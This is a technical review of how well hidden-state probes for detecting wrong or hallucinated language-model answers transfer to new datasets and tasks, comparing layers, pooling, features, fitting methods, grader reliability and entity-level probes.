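For some choices in building a probe, all the reasonable options score about the same in an in-distribution (ID) test but very differently on new data. Stacey and colleagues looked for such choices by changing one element at a time in a reference design, which applies SAPLMA's network to middle-layer hidden states averaged over the tokens of the answer. The table gives prediction-rejection ratios (PRR) on ProbeDriftLight, averaged over Llama and Gemma and over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. In the last column, the probes were trained on three summarisation datasets.

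| Design | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference design | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| Last answer token only | 0.57 | ≈0.30 | 0.09 |
| One random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Network with one more layer | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
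| Linear probe, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe, closed form | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The reference design's scores varied enough across random seeds on Llama that differences of less than about 0.1 in the last column could be due to chance.

### Layer

Using the last layer instead of the middle one lowers PRR by 0.06 on the training dataset and by 0.30 on a different task. A researcher who compared the two layers only in-distribution might well keep the last one. The gap also appears in the five-seed averages for SciQ, so it is not an accident of one training run.

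Stacey and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models with between 3 and 9 billion parameters. These are the averages, with layers counted from the middle of each model:

| Layer | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 before the middle | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 8 before | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 before | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Middle | 0.59 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
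| 4 after | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 8 after | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 12 after | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Last | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Stacey and colleagues describe in-distribution (ID) performance as broadly similar across layers, which is true only from the middle layer onwards. Across those layers, the ID average falls by only 0.04, while the score on a different task drops to a quarter of its value. The early layers are already clearly weaker in an ID test.

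Qwen-2.5-3B is the exception among the six models. Its middle layer scores 0.61 in distribution but only 0.03 on a different task, where its last layer scores 0.11. Its best layer, eight layers after the middle, scores 0.67 in distribution and 0.20 on the different task. The middle layer is therefore a good first guess for a new model, but it needs checking. A plausible reason for the general pattern is that the last layers mainly prepare the choice of the next token, which depends heavily on the task, but these experiments don't test that explanation.

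### Pooling

Probes that average the hidden states of an answer's tokens get almost the same in-distribution score as probes that use only the last token's hidden state, 0.58 versus 0.57. When the probes are trained on a different task, averaging scores 0.25 and using only the last token scores 0.09.

A leave-one-dataset-out test would have missed this difference too. Over the six models, both methods have a mean score of 0.27 in that condition, but averaging leads 0.20 to 0.08 on a different task. The size of the lead also depends on how the test answers are graded. On Llama it is 0.18 with GPT-5 as judge, 0.14 with AlignScore, 0.05 with exact matching and 0.03 with ROUGE-L. Averaging leads in all four cases, but the last two margins are within the noise.

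More surprisingly, a probe that reads one randomly chosen answer token scores 0.15 below the last-token probe in distribution but 0.11 above it on a different task. This may be because summaries usually end in a full stop, while trivia answers often end in part of a name. Training a probe only on the ends of summaries would then include few hidden states like those in the test. Random tokens give noisier information about each answer, but they cover more kinds of token.

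Including the question's tokens in the average lowers the in-distribution score from 0.58 to 0.33, so an in-distribution test can catch this mistake. The score on a different task falls to 0.06.

### Feature type

Probes can use inputs other than hidden states. Srey and colleagues compared 19 types of feature while keeping the probe and its training fixed. They tested five language models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 4 and 12 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA (questions about obscure entities) have short answers. BoolQ and StrategyQA (questions that require combining several facts) have yes-or-no answers. CommonsenseQA and ARC (school science questions) are multiple-choice.

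Srey and colleagues used about 1,000 answers per benchmark, four fifths of them for training. They fitted a separate linear probe by gradient descent for every combination of model, benchmark and feature. To measure transfer, they tested each probe on the other six benchmarks, which gives 42 pairs of a training and a test benchmark. In 10 of these pairs, both benchmarks use the same answer format.

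The features differ enormously in size. Joining the hidden states of all layers gives more than 135,000 numbers per answer for Llama-3.1-8B, while the feature called internal variance has three. The first of these is the circular variance, which measures how much the layers disagree in direction:

circular variance = 1 − ‖ average over layers of h_l / ‖h_l‖ ‖

Here h_l is the answer's average hidden state at layer l, and dividing h_l by its norm leaves only its direction. The circular variance is 0 if all layers point the same way, and 1 − 0.71 = 0.29 for two layers at right angles. The second number is the log determinant of the covariance matrix between layers, which is larger when the layers vary more independently. The third is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. Another compact feature, top-m probabilities, is the ten highest next-token probabilities at each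 step, averaged over the answer.

The table gives AUROCs for seven of the features. The first column averages five models and the other two are for Qwen-3-8B alone, so the differences along a row are only a rough guide to how much AUROC each feature loses.

| Feature | Same dataset, five models | Other dataset, same format | Other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
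| Hidden state of the last token at the last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Attention to recent tokens | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Top-m probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| SATMD's distances | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Hidden-state and attention features do best on the training dataset and still do well on another dataset with the same format. Across formats, internal variance scores 0.11 higher than the averaged hidden states. The lookback ratio, the feature behind Lookback Lens, has the highest score within a format, so a developer who tested only on similar datasets would have chosen it, but it is close to chance across formats.

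Srey and colleagues also count top-m probabilities among the features that keep more of their performance under shift. However, these probabilities score 0.59 at ranking answers across formats, which is lower than the score for averaged hidden states. Their performance drops less partly because it was lower before the shift.

There are three reasons to be cautious about internal variance's lead. First, it comes from one model and one seed, and the order of the features changed substantially on Gemma-3-12B. Second, the feature is adapted from earlier work by the same group. Third, none of the 19 features is the hidden state of a single middle layer. The last-token, last-layer feature combines the two choices that did badly in ProbeDrift, and averaging over all layers mixes strong layers with weak ones. A middle-layer probe might close much of the gap.

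A linear probe on a one-number feature can learn only a threshold and whether high values indicate right or wrong answers. If it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.66 becomes 0.34. Srey and colleagues found that probes trained on different benchmarks sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders. Entropy alone has an AUROC of 0.42 across formats, which suggests that its probes often learned the wrong direction for the test data. This instability also explains why some one-number features appear to improve under shift, since a probe trained elsewhere may learn the right direction by luck.

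*Between the Layers Lies the Truth* (Badash, Belinkov and Freiman, 2026) provides separate evidence for compact features that compare layers. The method applies the softmax function to each layer's hidden state to get a probability distribution, then measures how far each layer's distribution diverges from every other's. A model with 32 layers yields a grid of 1,024 numbers, from which a set of decision trees predicts correctness. Across three models, the method came within 1.8 percentage points of linear probes in distribution, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes how many flagged answers are real errors at each level of coverage. On other datasets it led by at most 2.86 points. The direction agrees with the internal variance result, but the gain in ranking is small. The classifier also differs between the two methods, so the decision trees may account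 for some of the gain.

### Architecture and fitting method

Making the network deeper or shallower hardly matters. In ProbeDriftLight, versions of SAPLMA with one more layer, one fewer or two fewer all score between 0.57 and 0.60 in distribution and between 0.21 and 0.24 on a different task. The two-layer transformer scores only 0.13 on the different task, but it also scores lower than the others in distribution.

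The two studies seem to disagree about linear probes. Stacey and colleagues conclude that linear probes can be substantially less robust than networks. Srey and colleagues recommend linear probes as the more stable choice, because their small network and their convolutional network generally did worse under transfer.

Most of this conflict comes from how the researchers fitted the probes. In ProbeDriftLight, a linear probe fitted by gradient descent scores 0.26 on a different task, which is within noise of SAPLMA's score. Linear probes fitted in closed form, by solving the least-squares equations directly, score only 0.05 there, or 0.11 with a ridge penalty on large weights and 0.16 after principal component analysis (PCA). PCA keeps only the directions in which the training data vary most. Srey and colleagues used gradient descent throughout, so they did not test closed-form linear probes.

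A standard result about least squares suggests why the fitting method matters. Take a principal direction of the training data with variance v, and ask what fraction of the exact least-squares weight a method assigns to it:

| Method | Fraction of the weight |
|---|---|
| Closed form | 1 |
| Ridge with penalty λ | v / (v + λ) |
| PCA | 1 for the directions with the most variance, 0 for the rest |
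| Gradient descent from zero, step size η, k steps | 1 − (1 − ηv)^k |

Suppose one direction has ηv = 0.5 and another has a hundredth of that variance, so ηv = 0.005. After 20 steps, gradient descent has fitted almost all of the weight in the first direction and 10% in the second. The closed-form solution fits both completely. Many low-variance directions fit the training labels only by coincidence, and their weights disturb the ranking if a new dataset varies more along them. The formula describes the simplest version of gradient descent. Stacey and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but the order of their results is consistent with it.

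The closed-form probe's weakness shows up even without a shift, since its in-distribution score of 0.39 is the lowest of any architecture Srey and colleagues tried. In-distribution results are more misleading when comparing a linear probe with a small network. They trained both on 128 labelled claims from biographies written by Qwen-3-8B. The network did slightly better on further biographies, with an AUROC of 0.74 against the linear probe's 0.72, but did worse on eight held-out domains, where it averaged 0.57 against 0.61.

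In-distribution evidence for simple probes is strong, but it has little bearing on transfer. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares correct and hallucinated answers that the datasets supply for the same prompts. Across three models and three datasets, logistic regression with a strong penalty on large weights reached an average AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve other architectures. Without the penalty, it scored 0.928. The direction δ from the average factual hidden state to the average hallucinated one scored 0.834, and removing δ from the hidden states reduced detection to chance.

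Lee and colleagues also found these directions to be orthogonal across datasets. If δ for dataset A is orthogonal to δ for dataset B, then B's right and wrong answers have the same average position along A's direction. A probe that used only A's direction would therefore give both groups the same average score, however well it worked on A. So a linear probe can be the best architecture on each dataset and still fail to transfer between them.

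### Training size and prompts

More data of the same kind improves in-distribution scores more reliably than it improves transfer. When Stacey and colleagues quadrupled the training set for Llama, the last-layer probe improved from 0.51 to 0.56 on its own dataset and from −0.10 to 0.09 on a different task. The middle-layer probe scored 0.30 on that other task with the original 1,800 answers, so switching layers helped more than collecting 5,400 more labels. With leave-one-dataset-out training, quadrupling the data raised the middle-layer probe's score from 0.36 to 0.40, a difference that could be noise.

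Srey and colleagues found, in tests on the training dataset, that 128 to 256 labels are enough for a useful probe. In their biography experiment, going from 64 to 256 labelled claims raised a linear probe's AUROC from 0.65 to 0.78 on biographies, but only from 0.58 to 0.62 on the eight held-out domains. A learning curve measured in distribution would greatly overstate how much the extra labels help on other subjects.

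The prompt used to collect the training answers changes the hidden states that the probe learns from. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to answer directly, to give one sentence of reasoning first, or to reason step by step. On ARC and CommonsenseQA, reasoning didn't make the answers less accurate, but it often made errors harder for a probe to detect. Detection was generally worst with one sentence of reasoning and partly recovered with longer reasoning. Results were similar on StrategyQA. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, reasoning made Gemma's answers more accurate and its errors easier to detect.

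They suggest that a one-sentence explanation dilutes an average over tokens by adding stock phrases that carry little information about correctness. Their follow-up on StrategyQA only partly supports this. Averaging over the answer's own tokens instead of the whole response improved some hidden-state features but severely weakened several probability features. They recommend direct answers as the default because these take little compute and give stable results.

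All of these prompt comparisons trained and tested each probe under the same prompt, so they don't show whether a probe trained on direct answers still works on answers given with reasoning. Simhi and colleagues found that probes transferred well between prompts, but their prompts varied the persona and framing, not the amount of reasoning.

### The conflict over token probabilities

Srey and colleagues list top-m probabilities among the robust features, whereas Stacey and colleagues found token probabilities less effective as the only input to SAPLMA's network. The two findings mostly agree when one compares the scores themselves instead of the share of performance retained. An AUROC of 0.59 across formats is weak, so in both studies a probe trained only on token probabilities ranks answers poorly on a different task.

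The results for maximum sequence probability (MSP) are harder to reconcile. On Llama's short answers in ProbeDrift, MSP has a good PRR of 0.57 and beats nearly every probe under shift. In the factorised study, its AUROC is 0.57 both on the training dataset and across formats, which is not far above chance.

The gap arises partly because the two studies use the name MSP for different quantities. ProbeDrift multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens, whereas Srey and colleagues average the highest probability at each step, which removes the effect of length. Perplexity also removes that effect, but on Llama's short answers it did worse than MSP only on SciQ. Length can therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

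ProbeDrift also uses MSP untrained, so low probability always means high uncertainty. Srey and colleagues fit a probe to it, and that probe can learn the wrong direction. The models and questions also differ. ProbeDrift's main results come from models without instruction tuning (extra training to follow requests), while four of the five models in the factorised study have had it. Four of its seven benchmarks require a yes or no or a multiple-choice letter instead of a short free answer. No experiment has varied these factors separately. An easy first step would be to compute the untrained product of probabilities on the answers from the factorised study, which would remove the first two differences.

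### Predicting disagreement instead of correctness

The training target is another design choice. Kossen and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024, which learn to predict how much a model's answers to the same question would disagree. To build the target, one samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups:

H = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

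If seven of ten answers are Paris, two are Lyon and one is Marseille, the entropy is 0.80 with natural logarithms. If all ten are Paris, it is 0. Kossen and colleagues divided the entropies into high and low and trained a linear classifier on hidden states to predict which group an entropy falls in. After training, the probe needs no further sampling.

Probes trained to predict the entropy of a model's sampled answers reportedly transfer better than probes trained on correctness. This may be because disagreement among the answers is a property of the model and doesn't depend on a dataset's reference answers or grading rules. But disagreement doesn't always indicate error. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has an entropy of 0, so the probe is trained to treat a consistent error as a confident answer. If such errors are common in the new dataset, the probe will miss them even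 if it predicts the entropy perfectly.

Semantic entropy's scores show roughly how well a probe trained to predict it can do. When Stacey and colleagues computed semantic entropy from actual samples, its average PRR was 0.51 on Llama's short answers and 0.53 on Gemma's. A probe that reproduced it exactly on new data would score higher than a middle-layer SAPLMA probe trained with leave-one-dataset-out, but lower than MSP. A probe might exceed this limit, because entropy estimated from a few samples is noisy and the probe may smooth out some of the noise. On long answers, semantic entropy scores only 0.04 and 0.06, so predicting it there is of little use.

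Direct comparisons give mixed results. Kossen and colleagues tested leave-one-dataset-out transfer but not transfer from a different task. In the ICR Probe experiments on Gemma-2, the probe trained on disagreement lost slightly more AUROC on unfamiliar datasets than SAPLMA did. Cao and colleagues had better results with a related target, multiple-choice confidence, but their measure combined ranking with calibration. On this evidence, such targets plausibly improve transfer between similar question-answering datasets, but whether they improve transfer between tasks is untested.

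A more certain advantage of semantic entropy probes is that they need no reference answers. A developer can collect the new users' questions, sample answers to them and train the probe on the kind of data it will be used on. This avoids the dataset shift, so the probe doesn't have to generalize across it.

### Tuning on shifted data

Developers usually choose a layer, a pooling method and the training settings by comparing in-distribution (ID) scores, measured on held-out answers from the training dataset. Stacey and colleagues argue that this kind of tuning is unlikely to improve robustness much. They didn't test this experimentally, but in a rough check using their layer results, the ID score would have been a good guide for choosing a layer. Picking the layer with the best ID score for each of the six models gives an average of about 0.23 on a different task, compared with 0.25 for the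 best layers chosen in hindsight, 0.20 for always using the middle layer and 0.05 for always using the last.

In-distribution validation is a poor guide to several design choices. The last answer token scores much higher than a random one in distribution, but the order reverses on a different task. The lookback ratio also scores higher than internal variance in distribution, although internal variance is much better across formats on Qwen-3-8B. Even when validation ranks two options correctly, the difference can be too small to detect. On Llama, averaging the answer's tokens beats taking the last one by 0.59 to 0.58 in distribution. If a developer sets aside 360 of 1,800 SciQ answers for validation, only about 25 of them are wrong, which is far too few to detect a difference of 0.01.

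A developer who expects a shift therefore needs a second validation set that differs from the training data. Using the final test set for this purpose would make the reported score too optimistic, because the chosen design would be the one that happened to suit those answers. With several labelled datasets, the steps are:

1. Put one dataset aside for the final test.
2. Hold out each of the others in turn, train every candidate design on the rest, and score it on the one held out.
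3. Choose the design with the best average score, retrain it on all the datasets except the test set, and test it once.

This requires training 72 small probes, one for each combination of the eight candidate layers and the nine datasets other than the test set. Training them takes little compute once the hidden states are stored, since the language model doesn't have to run again.

The shift used for validation should resemble the one expected in use. Holding out one dataset at a time would not have revealed the advantage of averaging tokens, which appears only when the task changes. To prepare for a new task, a developer should hold out whole tasks, for example by training on summaries and validating on questions, then swapping the two. The final test should use a third task, if one is available.

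Shifted validation scores also vary a lot between seeds, so a single run on one validation dataset could easily favour the wrong design. Averaging over five seeds would cut that variation by more than half, and using several validation datasets would make the result depend less on the quirks of any one. If the difference between two designs is still within the noise, the in-distribution score is a reasonable way to choose between them.

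## Correctness labels and long answers

Choosing a probe design using shifted data helps only if the correctness labels are reliable. Nearly all labels in this literature come from automatic graders, which can disagree about the same answer. The choice of grader mostly changes how high a probe scores on short answers, but on long answers it can determine whether the probe seems to transfer at all.

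### How automatic graders work

Exact match, the strictest grader, accepts an answer only if it equals a reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects "the Nile River" when the reference is "Nile". It is useless for summaries because two summaries of the same article are almost never identical.

ROUGE-L gives partial credit for shared wording. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Dividing the length of this sequence by the number of words in the answer gives the precision, and dividing it by the number of words in the reference gives the recall. The usual score combines the two:

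F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The precision is 1/6, the recall is 1 and F1 is 0.29, so this correct answer is marked wrong at the common threshold of 0.5. "Henry VII of England" has an F1 of 0.75 against the reference "Henry VIII of England", so it is marked correct even though it names the wrong king. Recall alone doesn't penalize extra words. But *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński et al., 2025) points out that a model can then score well by giving several answers, one of which is correct.

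AlignScore uses a small language model, RoBERTa, fine-tuned to judge whether one text follows from another and to verify claims. It can recognize a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. It has trouble when the answer is much less detailed than the reference, which may be why it gave low scores to bare yes-or-no answers on PubMedQA.

A language-model judge receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict. Stacey and colleagues let GPT-5 give scores between 0 and 1 because yes-or-no verdicts marked so few answers wrong on some datasets that the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) became unstable. A judge costs more than the other graders, and its verdicts depend on the model and the prompt. If the same model judges the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes can appear in both and make the uncertainty score look better than it is.

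### Checks against human judgement

Stacey and colleagues ran a small check of all four graders. One member of the team looked at pairs of answers and decided which was better, without seeing the automatic scores. The measure of agreement is Somers' D:

D = (pairs the grader orders as the human did − pairs it orders the other way) / all pairs with a human preference

A grader that always agrees has a D of 1, and one that guesses has a D of about 0. Without ties, a D of 0.32 means that the grader ordered 66% of the pairs correctly. Each dataset contributed 50 pairs, and the brackets give 95% bootstrap intervals:

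| Grader | SciQ | TriviaQA | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.44 [0.30, 0.58] | 0.76 [0.64, 0.88] | 0.00 [0.00, 0.00] |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 [0.72, 0.96] | 0.92 [0.82, 1.00] | 0.48 [0.24, 0.72] |
| AlignScore | 0.84 [0.68, 0.96] | 0.84 [0.68, 0.96] | 0.32 [0.04, 0.56] |
| GPT-5 as judge | 0.80 [0.68, 0.90] | 0.94 [0.86, 1.00] | 0.52 [0.30, 0.74] |

On short answers, ROUGE-L, AlignScore and the judge all agree well with the human, and the intervals are too wide to rank them. On XSum's summaries, all three agree with the human much less, and AlignScore's interval reaches almost down to chance. Stacey and colleagues call this a sanity check, which is a fair description given that it used one evaluator and 50 pairs. The check didn't include PubMedQA, the dataset where disagreement between the graders matters most.

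The check also misses labeling errors in pairs where the evaluator had no preference, because Somers' D excludes those pairs. On SciQ, they were 211 of the 261 pairs. For example, if both answers in a pair are right but ROUGE-L gives one 1.0 and the other 0.3, the check doesn't count this as an error. PRR depends on that difference, so the labels may be noisier in use than a D of 0.86 suggests.

A second check supports this concern. Srey and colleagues had a human annotator grade 100 answers from Qwen-3-8B on each of TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

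κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, used as a judge, had kappas between 0.82 and 0.96. ROUGE-L and AlignScore, both with a threshold of 0.5, had kappas between 0.68 and 0.76 on TriviaQA and PopQA. On SciQ, their kappas were only 0.23 and 0.22, and they agreed with the annotator on 55% and 60% of answers. Both graders did well on SciQ in the other check. The threshold probably explains part of the difference, since a score can rank answers sensibly even when 0.5 is the wrong cutoff. The two checks also used different language models, and ROUGE-L's F1 for right answers is lower when the model is wordier.

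Santilli and colleagues collected the largest set of human labels of the three, with four annotators for each of 450 answers. Prompted judges and AlignScore agreed most closely with the annotators. The results for ROUGE-L F1 and SentenceBERT, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between tasks.

### When the label and the score share a bias

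If a grader's mistakes are unrelated to a method's uncertainty scores, they pull the method's AUROC towards 0.5 but don't favor one method over another. Santilli and colleagues prove that mistakes correlated with the scores can favor some methods over others. Their main example is answer length, since many uncertainty methods and graders depend on it.

If a grader wrongly rejects long answers, counting words can seem to predict errors almost as well as a probe that detects them. Suppose a model writes 100 short and 100 long answers, and 30 of each are wrong. The grader catches every error but also rejects half of the right long answers because of their extra words, so it marks 65 long and 30 short answers as wrong. Counting words has a true AUROC of 0.50 but gets 0.68 with these labels. A probe with a true AUROC of 0.80, whose scores don't depend on length, gets 0.69 because 35 of the 95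 answers marked wrong are right. The gap between the two methods shrinks from 0.30 to 0.01. If the grader's 35 mistakes were spread evenly across short and long answers, the probe would still get 0.69, but counting words would get 0.50.

Santilli and colleagues found this pattern in real data when they compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, on four datasets and four models. Counting tokens or characters was competitive when the labels came from word overlap or text similarity, but came last when the labels came from judges. The ranking of sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes also changed considerably with the grader. Janiak and colleagues (2025), cited by Srey and colleagues, found in *The Illusion of Progress* that ROUGE can agree poorly with human judgements of factuality and lead to wrong conclusions about hallucination detectors.

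Maximum sequence probability (MSP) falls with every added token, so a grader that penalizes long answers will make MSP look better than it is. This length bias probably doesn't fully explain why MSP beats transferred probes on short answers, because the result holds when the grader is AlignScore, whose scores showed no dependence on length in the data of Santilli and colleagues. The best check would be an MSP score with a judge as grader, but that result is still missing.

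If the grader that labels a probe's training data penalizes long answers, the probe can learn to detect length, and it will then appear to work when tested on labels from the same grader. Unlike a shortcut tied to one dataset, this one can keep working on a new dataset because the grader stays the same.

### Training with one grader and testing with another

One way to look for this problem is to train a probe with one grader's labels and test it with another's. Stacey and colleagues did so for a middle-layer SAPLMA probe on Llama-3.1-8B. On SciQ and TriviaQA, the average in-distribution PRR was highest when the two graders matched:

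| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Judge | AlignScore | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that a judge gives a more generalizable training signal. The shifted results support this, since training with the judge was better in both conditions whichever grader supplied the test labels. But when AlignScore supplied them, the gains were 0.04 and 0.01, well within the variation between random seeds. The gains were larger when the judge also graded the test, and some of that improvement may come from learning the judge's grading tendencies.

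Srey and colleagues likewise recommend training on judge labels, because these gave the highest AUROCs on short answers. However, they tested every probe against the judge's verdicts, which gave an advantage to probes trained on labels from the same judge. This is less worrying because the judge agreed closely with their human annotator, but the advantage remains.

### Long answers in ProbeDrift

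With AlignScore as the grader, no method tested in ProbeDrift transfers usefully on long answers. The middle-layer SAPLMA probe has an average PRR of 0.32 on XSum, CNN/Daily Mail and PubMedQA when trained on the test dataset, for both Llama and Gemma. In the four shifted conditions, it scores between 0.03 and 0.12 on Llama and between −0.05 and 0.10 on Gemma. No other probe or hybrid method exceeds 0.12 under shift on either model. Untrained methods also score poorly. MSP averages −0.01 on Llama and −0.10 on Gemma, and the best of the methods that sample several answers reach 0.10 and 0.07.

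Changing the probe doesn't help either. Stacey and colleagues varied the layer, the architecture and the way of combining tokens on PubMedQA. With leave-one-dataset-out training, no variant scored above 0.01 when averaged over both models.

Changing the grader does make a difference. The next table gives the PRR of the middle-layer probe on PubMedQA with Llama:

| Training labels | Test labels | Same dataset | Leave-one-dataset-out | Different task |
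|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | ROUGE-L | 0.40 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| AlignScore | Judge | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Judge | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| Judge | ROUGE-L | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.02 |
| Judge | Judge | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

Using AlignScore throughout would suggest that the probe's performance collapses when its training mixture leaves out PubMedQA. Using the judge throughout would instead show a moderate drop, from 0.69 to 0.31, and an even smaller one after training on summaries.

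The intermediate rows help separate the effects of the two labels. With leave-one-dataset-out training, the score of the probe trained on AlignScore labels rises from 0.04 to 0.32 when only the test labels change. Training on the judge's labels as well doesn't raise it further, so the apparent collapse in this condition is entirely due to how the test answers were graded. After training on summaries, the judge's training labels seem to raise the score from 0.06 to 0.46, but the 0.06 may be an unlucky result. A probe trained with AlignScore labels on SamSum alone, one of the three summarisation datasets, scores 0.37 on the same judged answers.

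The probe trained on the judge's PubMedQA labels ranks answers well when the judge grades them but backwards when ROUGE-L does, so the two graders must order the answers very differently. Bare yes-or-no answers are a plausible cause. They share almost no words with a reference written as a full conclusion, so ROUGE-L must score them low, while a judge may accept them if the yes or no is right. They can't account for all of the difficulty, because Stacey and colleagues found that separating them from longer answers was not enough for good performance with AlignScore.

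The experiment shows that the choice of grader can reverse a verdict about robustness, but not that probes are robust on long answers. It covers one dataset and one model, and the judge found only 5% of the answers entirely wrong and 17% partly wrong. Nobody has checked these labels against human judgement, so the probe may have reached 0.69 by detecting errors or by picking up on predictable patterns in GPT-5's grading. Scoring both probes on a few hundred PubMedQA answers graded by biomedical experts would help to decide between these explanations.

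A judge seems unlikely to fix the poor results on the other long datasets. When Stacey and colleagues used the judge only to grade the test answers, the score on XSum of a probe trained on a mixture of question-answering datasets rose from 0.12 to 0.29. On CNN/Daily Mail it hardly changed, from 0.05 to 0.08, and after training on MedQUAD alone it fell from −0.04 to −0.19. In the shifted conditions, the judged scores averaged between 0.08 and 0.14 across the three long datasets. They did not report results on summaries for a probe trained on the judge's labels.

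### Why a long answer needs more than one score

A long answer usually contains both right and wrong statements, a more basic problem that better grading would not solve. Suppose each claim in a model's answers independently has a 5% chance of being wrong. An answer with 5 claims then has a 23% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with 20 claims has a 64% chance. If one error makes an answer wrong, a method that only counts claims will rank the answers quite well without detecting any errors. A graded label such as the share of correct claims avoids this, but it gives almost the same score to an answer that misspells a name and one that recommends a fatal dose.

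The probe's input has a similar weakness when it is averaged over the whole answer. If a wrong date takes up 2 tokens of a 50-token answer, it contributes 4% of the averaged hidden state, and the rest comes from tokens that may have nothing to do with the error. Even if the probe detected the error, its score would not show the reader which part to check.

Claim-level methods split the text into short claims that someone can verify separately, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw". These claims often differ from the original wording because pronouns have to be replaced with names, so the researcher must also record which tokens each claim came from. The uncertainty heads of Shelmanov and colleagues work at this level. A claim-level probe can cover any factual statement, but it usually cannot score one until the sentence is complete.

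Entity-level methods score names, dates, places, citations and similar items in the text. An entity has clear boundaries, so every token in it can carry the same label, and a probe can flag a possible error while the model is still writing. But many errors involve no invented entity. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" contains a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is false.

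### Training on labelled entities

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built a large training set for entity-level probes. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts asking for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones on further topics, biographies, citations and court cases. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, then marked the entities in each model's answers and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. The researchers counted the last two categories as hallucinated.

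A human annotator agreed with only 84% of these labels in a sample of 50. In a second test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labeling procedure caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Counting unverifiable entities as hallucinated may also train a probe to detect obscure names, whether or not they are real.

The probe is a linear classifier that gives every token i a probability pᵢ of belonging to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. The training loss has two parts:

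loss = (1 − ω) × Σ over tokens wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω × Σ over entities BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, yᵢ and yₛ are the labels of token i and entity s, and wᵢ gives tokens inside an entity ten times the weight of others. The second part requires only one token in a hallucinated entity to score high, which suits a phrase like "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. During training ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all tokens and then mainly from the most informative one in each entity.

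A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inside the language model. This changes the model, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a penalty that keeps its output probabilities close to the original model's. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B before the slash and Llama-3.3-70B after it. The baseline is the best of perplexity, token entropy and semantic entropy.

| Test set | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Best untrained baseline |
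|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.76 / 0.71 |
| HealthBench | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.67 / 0.65 |
| TriviaQA | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| MATH | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.79 |

The probes trained on neither HealthBench's medical prompts nor MATH's mathematics problems. The HealthBench result is the best evidence so far that a probe can transfer on long answers, because the probes do as well there as on LongFact and beat the untrained baselines by about 0.2. However, the shift is fairly mild, since HealthBench and LongFact both ask for long factual answers and the same procedure labelled the entities in both. The probes also miss many errors. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities, the probes with adapters catch about 70% of the hallucinated ones.

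Obeso and colleagues also tested transfer between short and long answers, using linear probes on the smaller Llama. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on TriviaQA itself. On LongFact, TriviaQA-trained probes stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind probes trained on long answers, however many short answers they were trained on. Cheap short examples therefore can't fully replace long ones when training a probe to monitor long answers.

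### Reading another model's text

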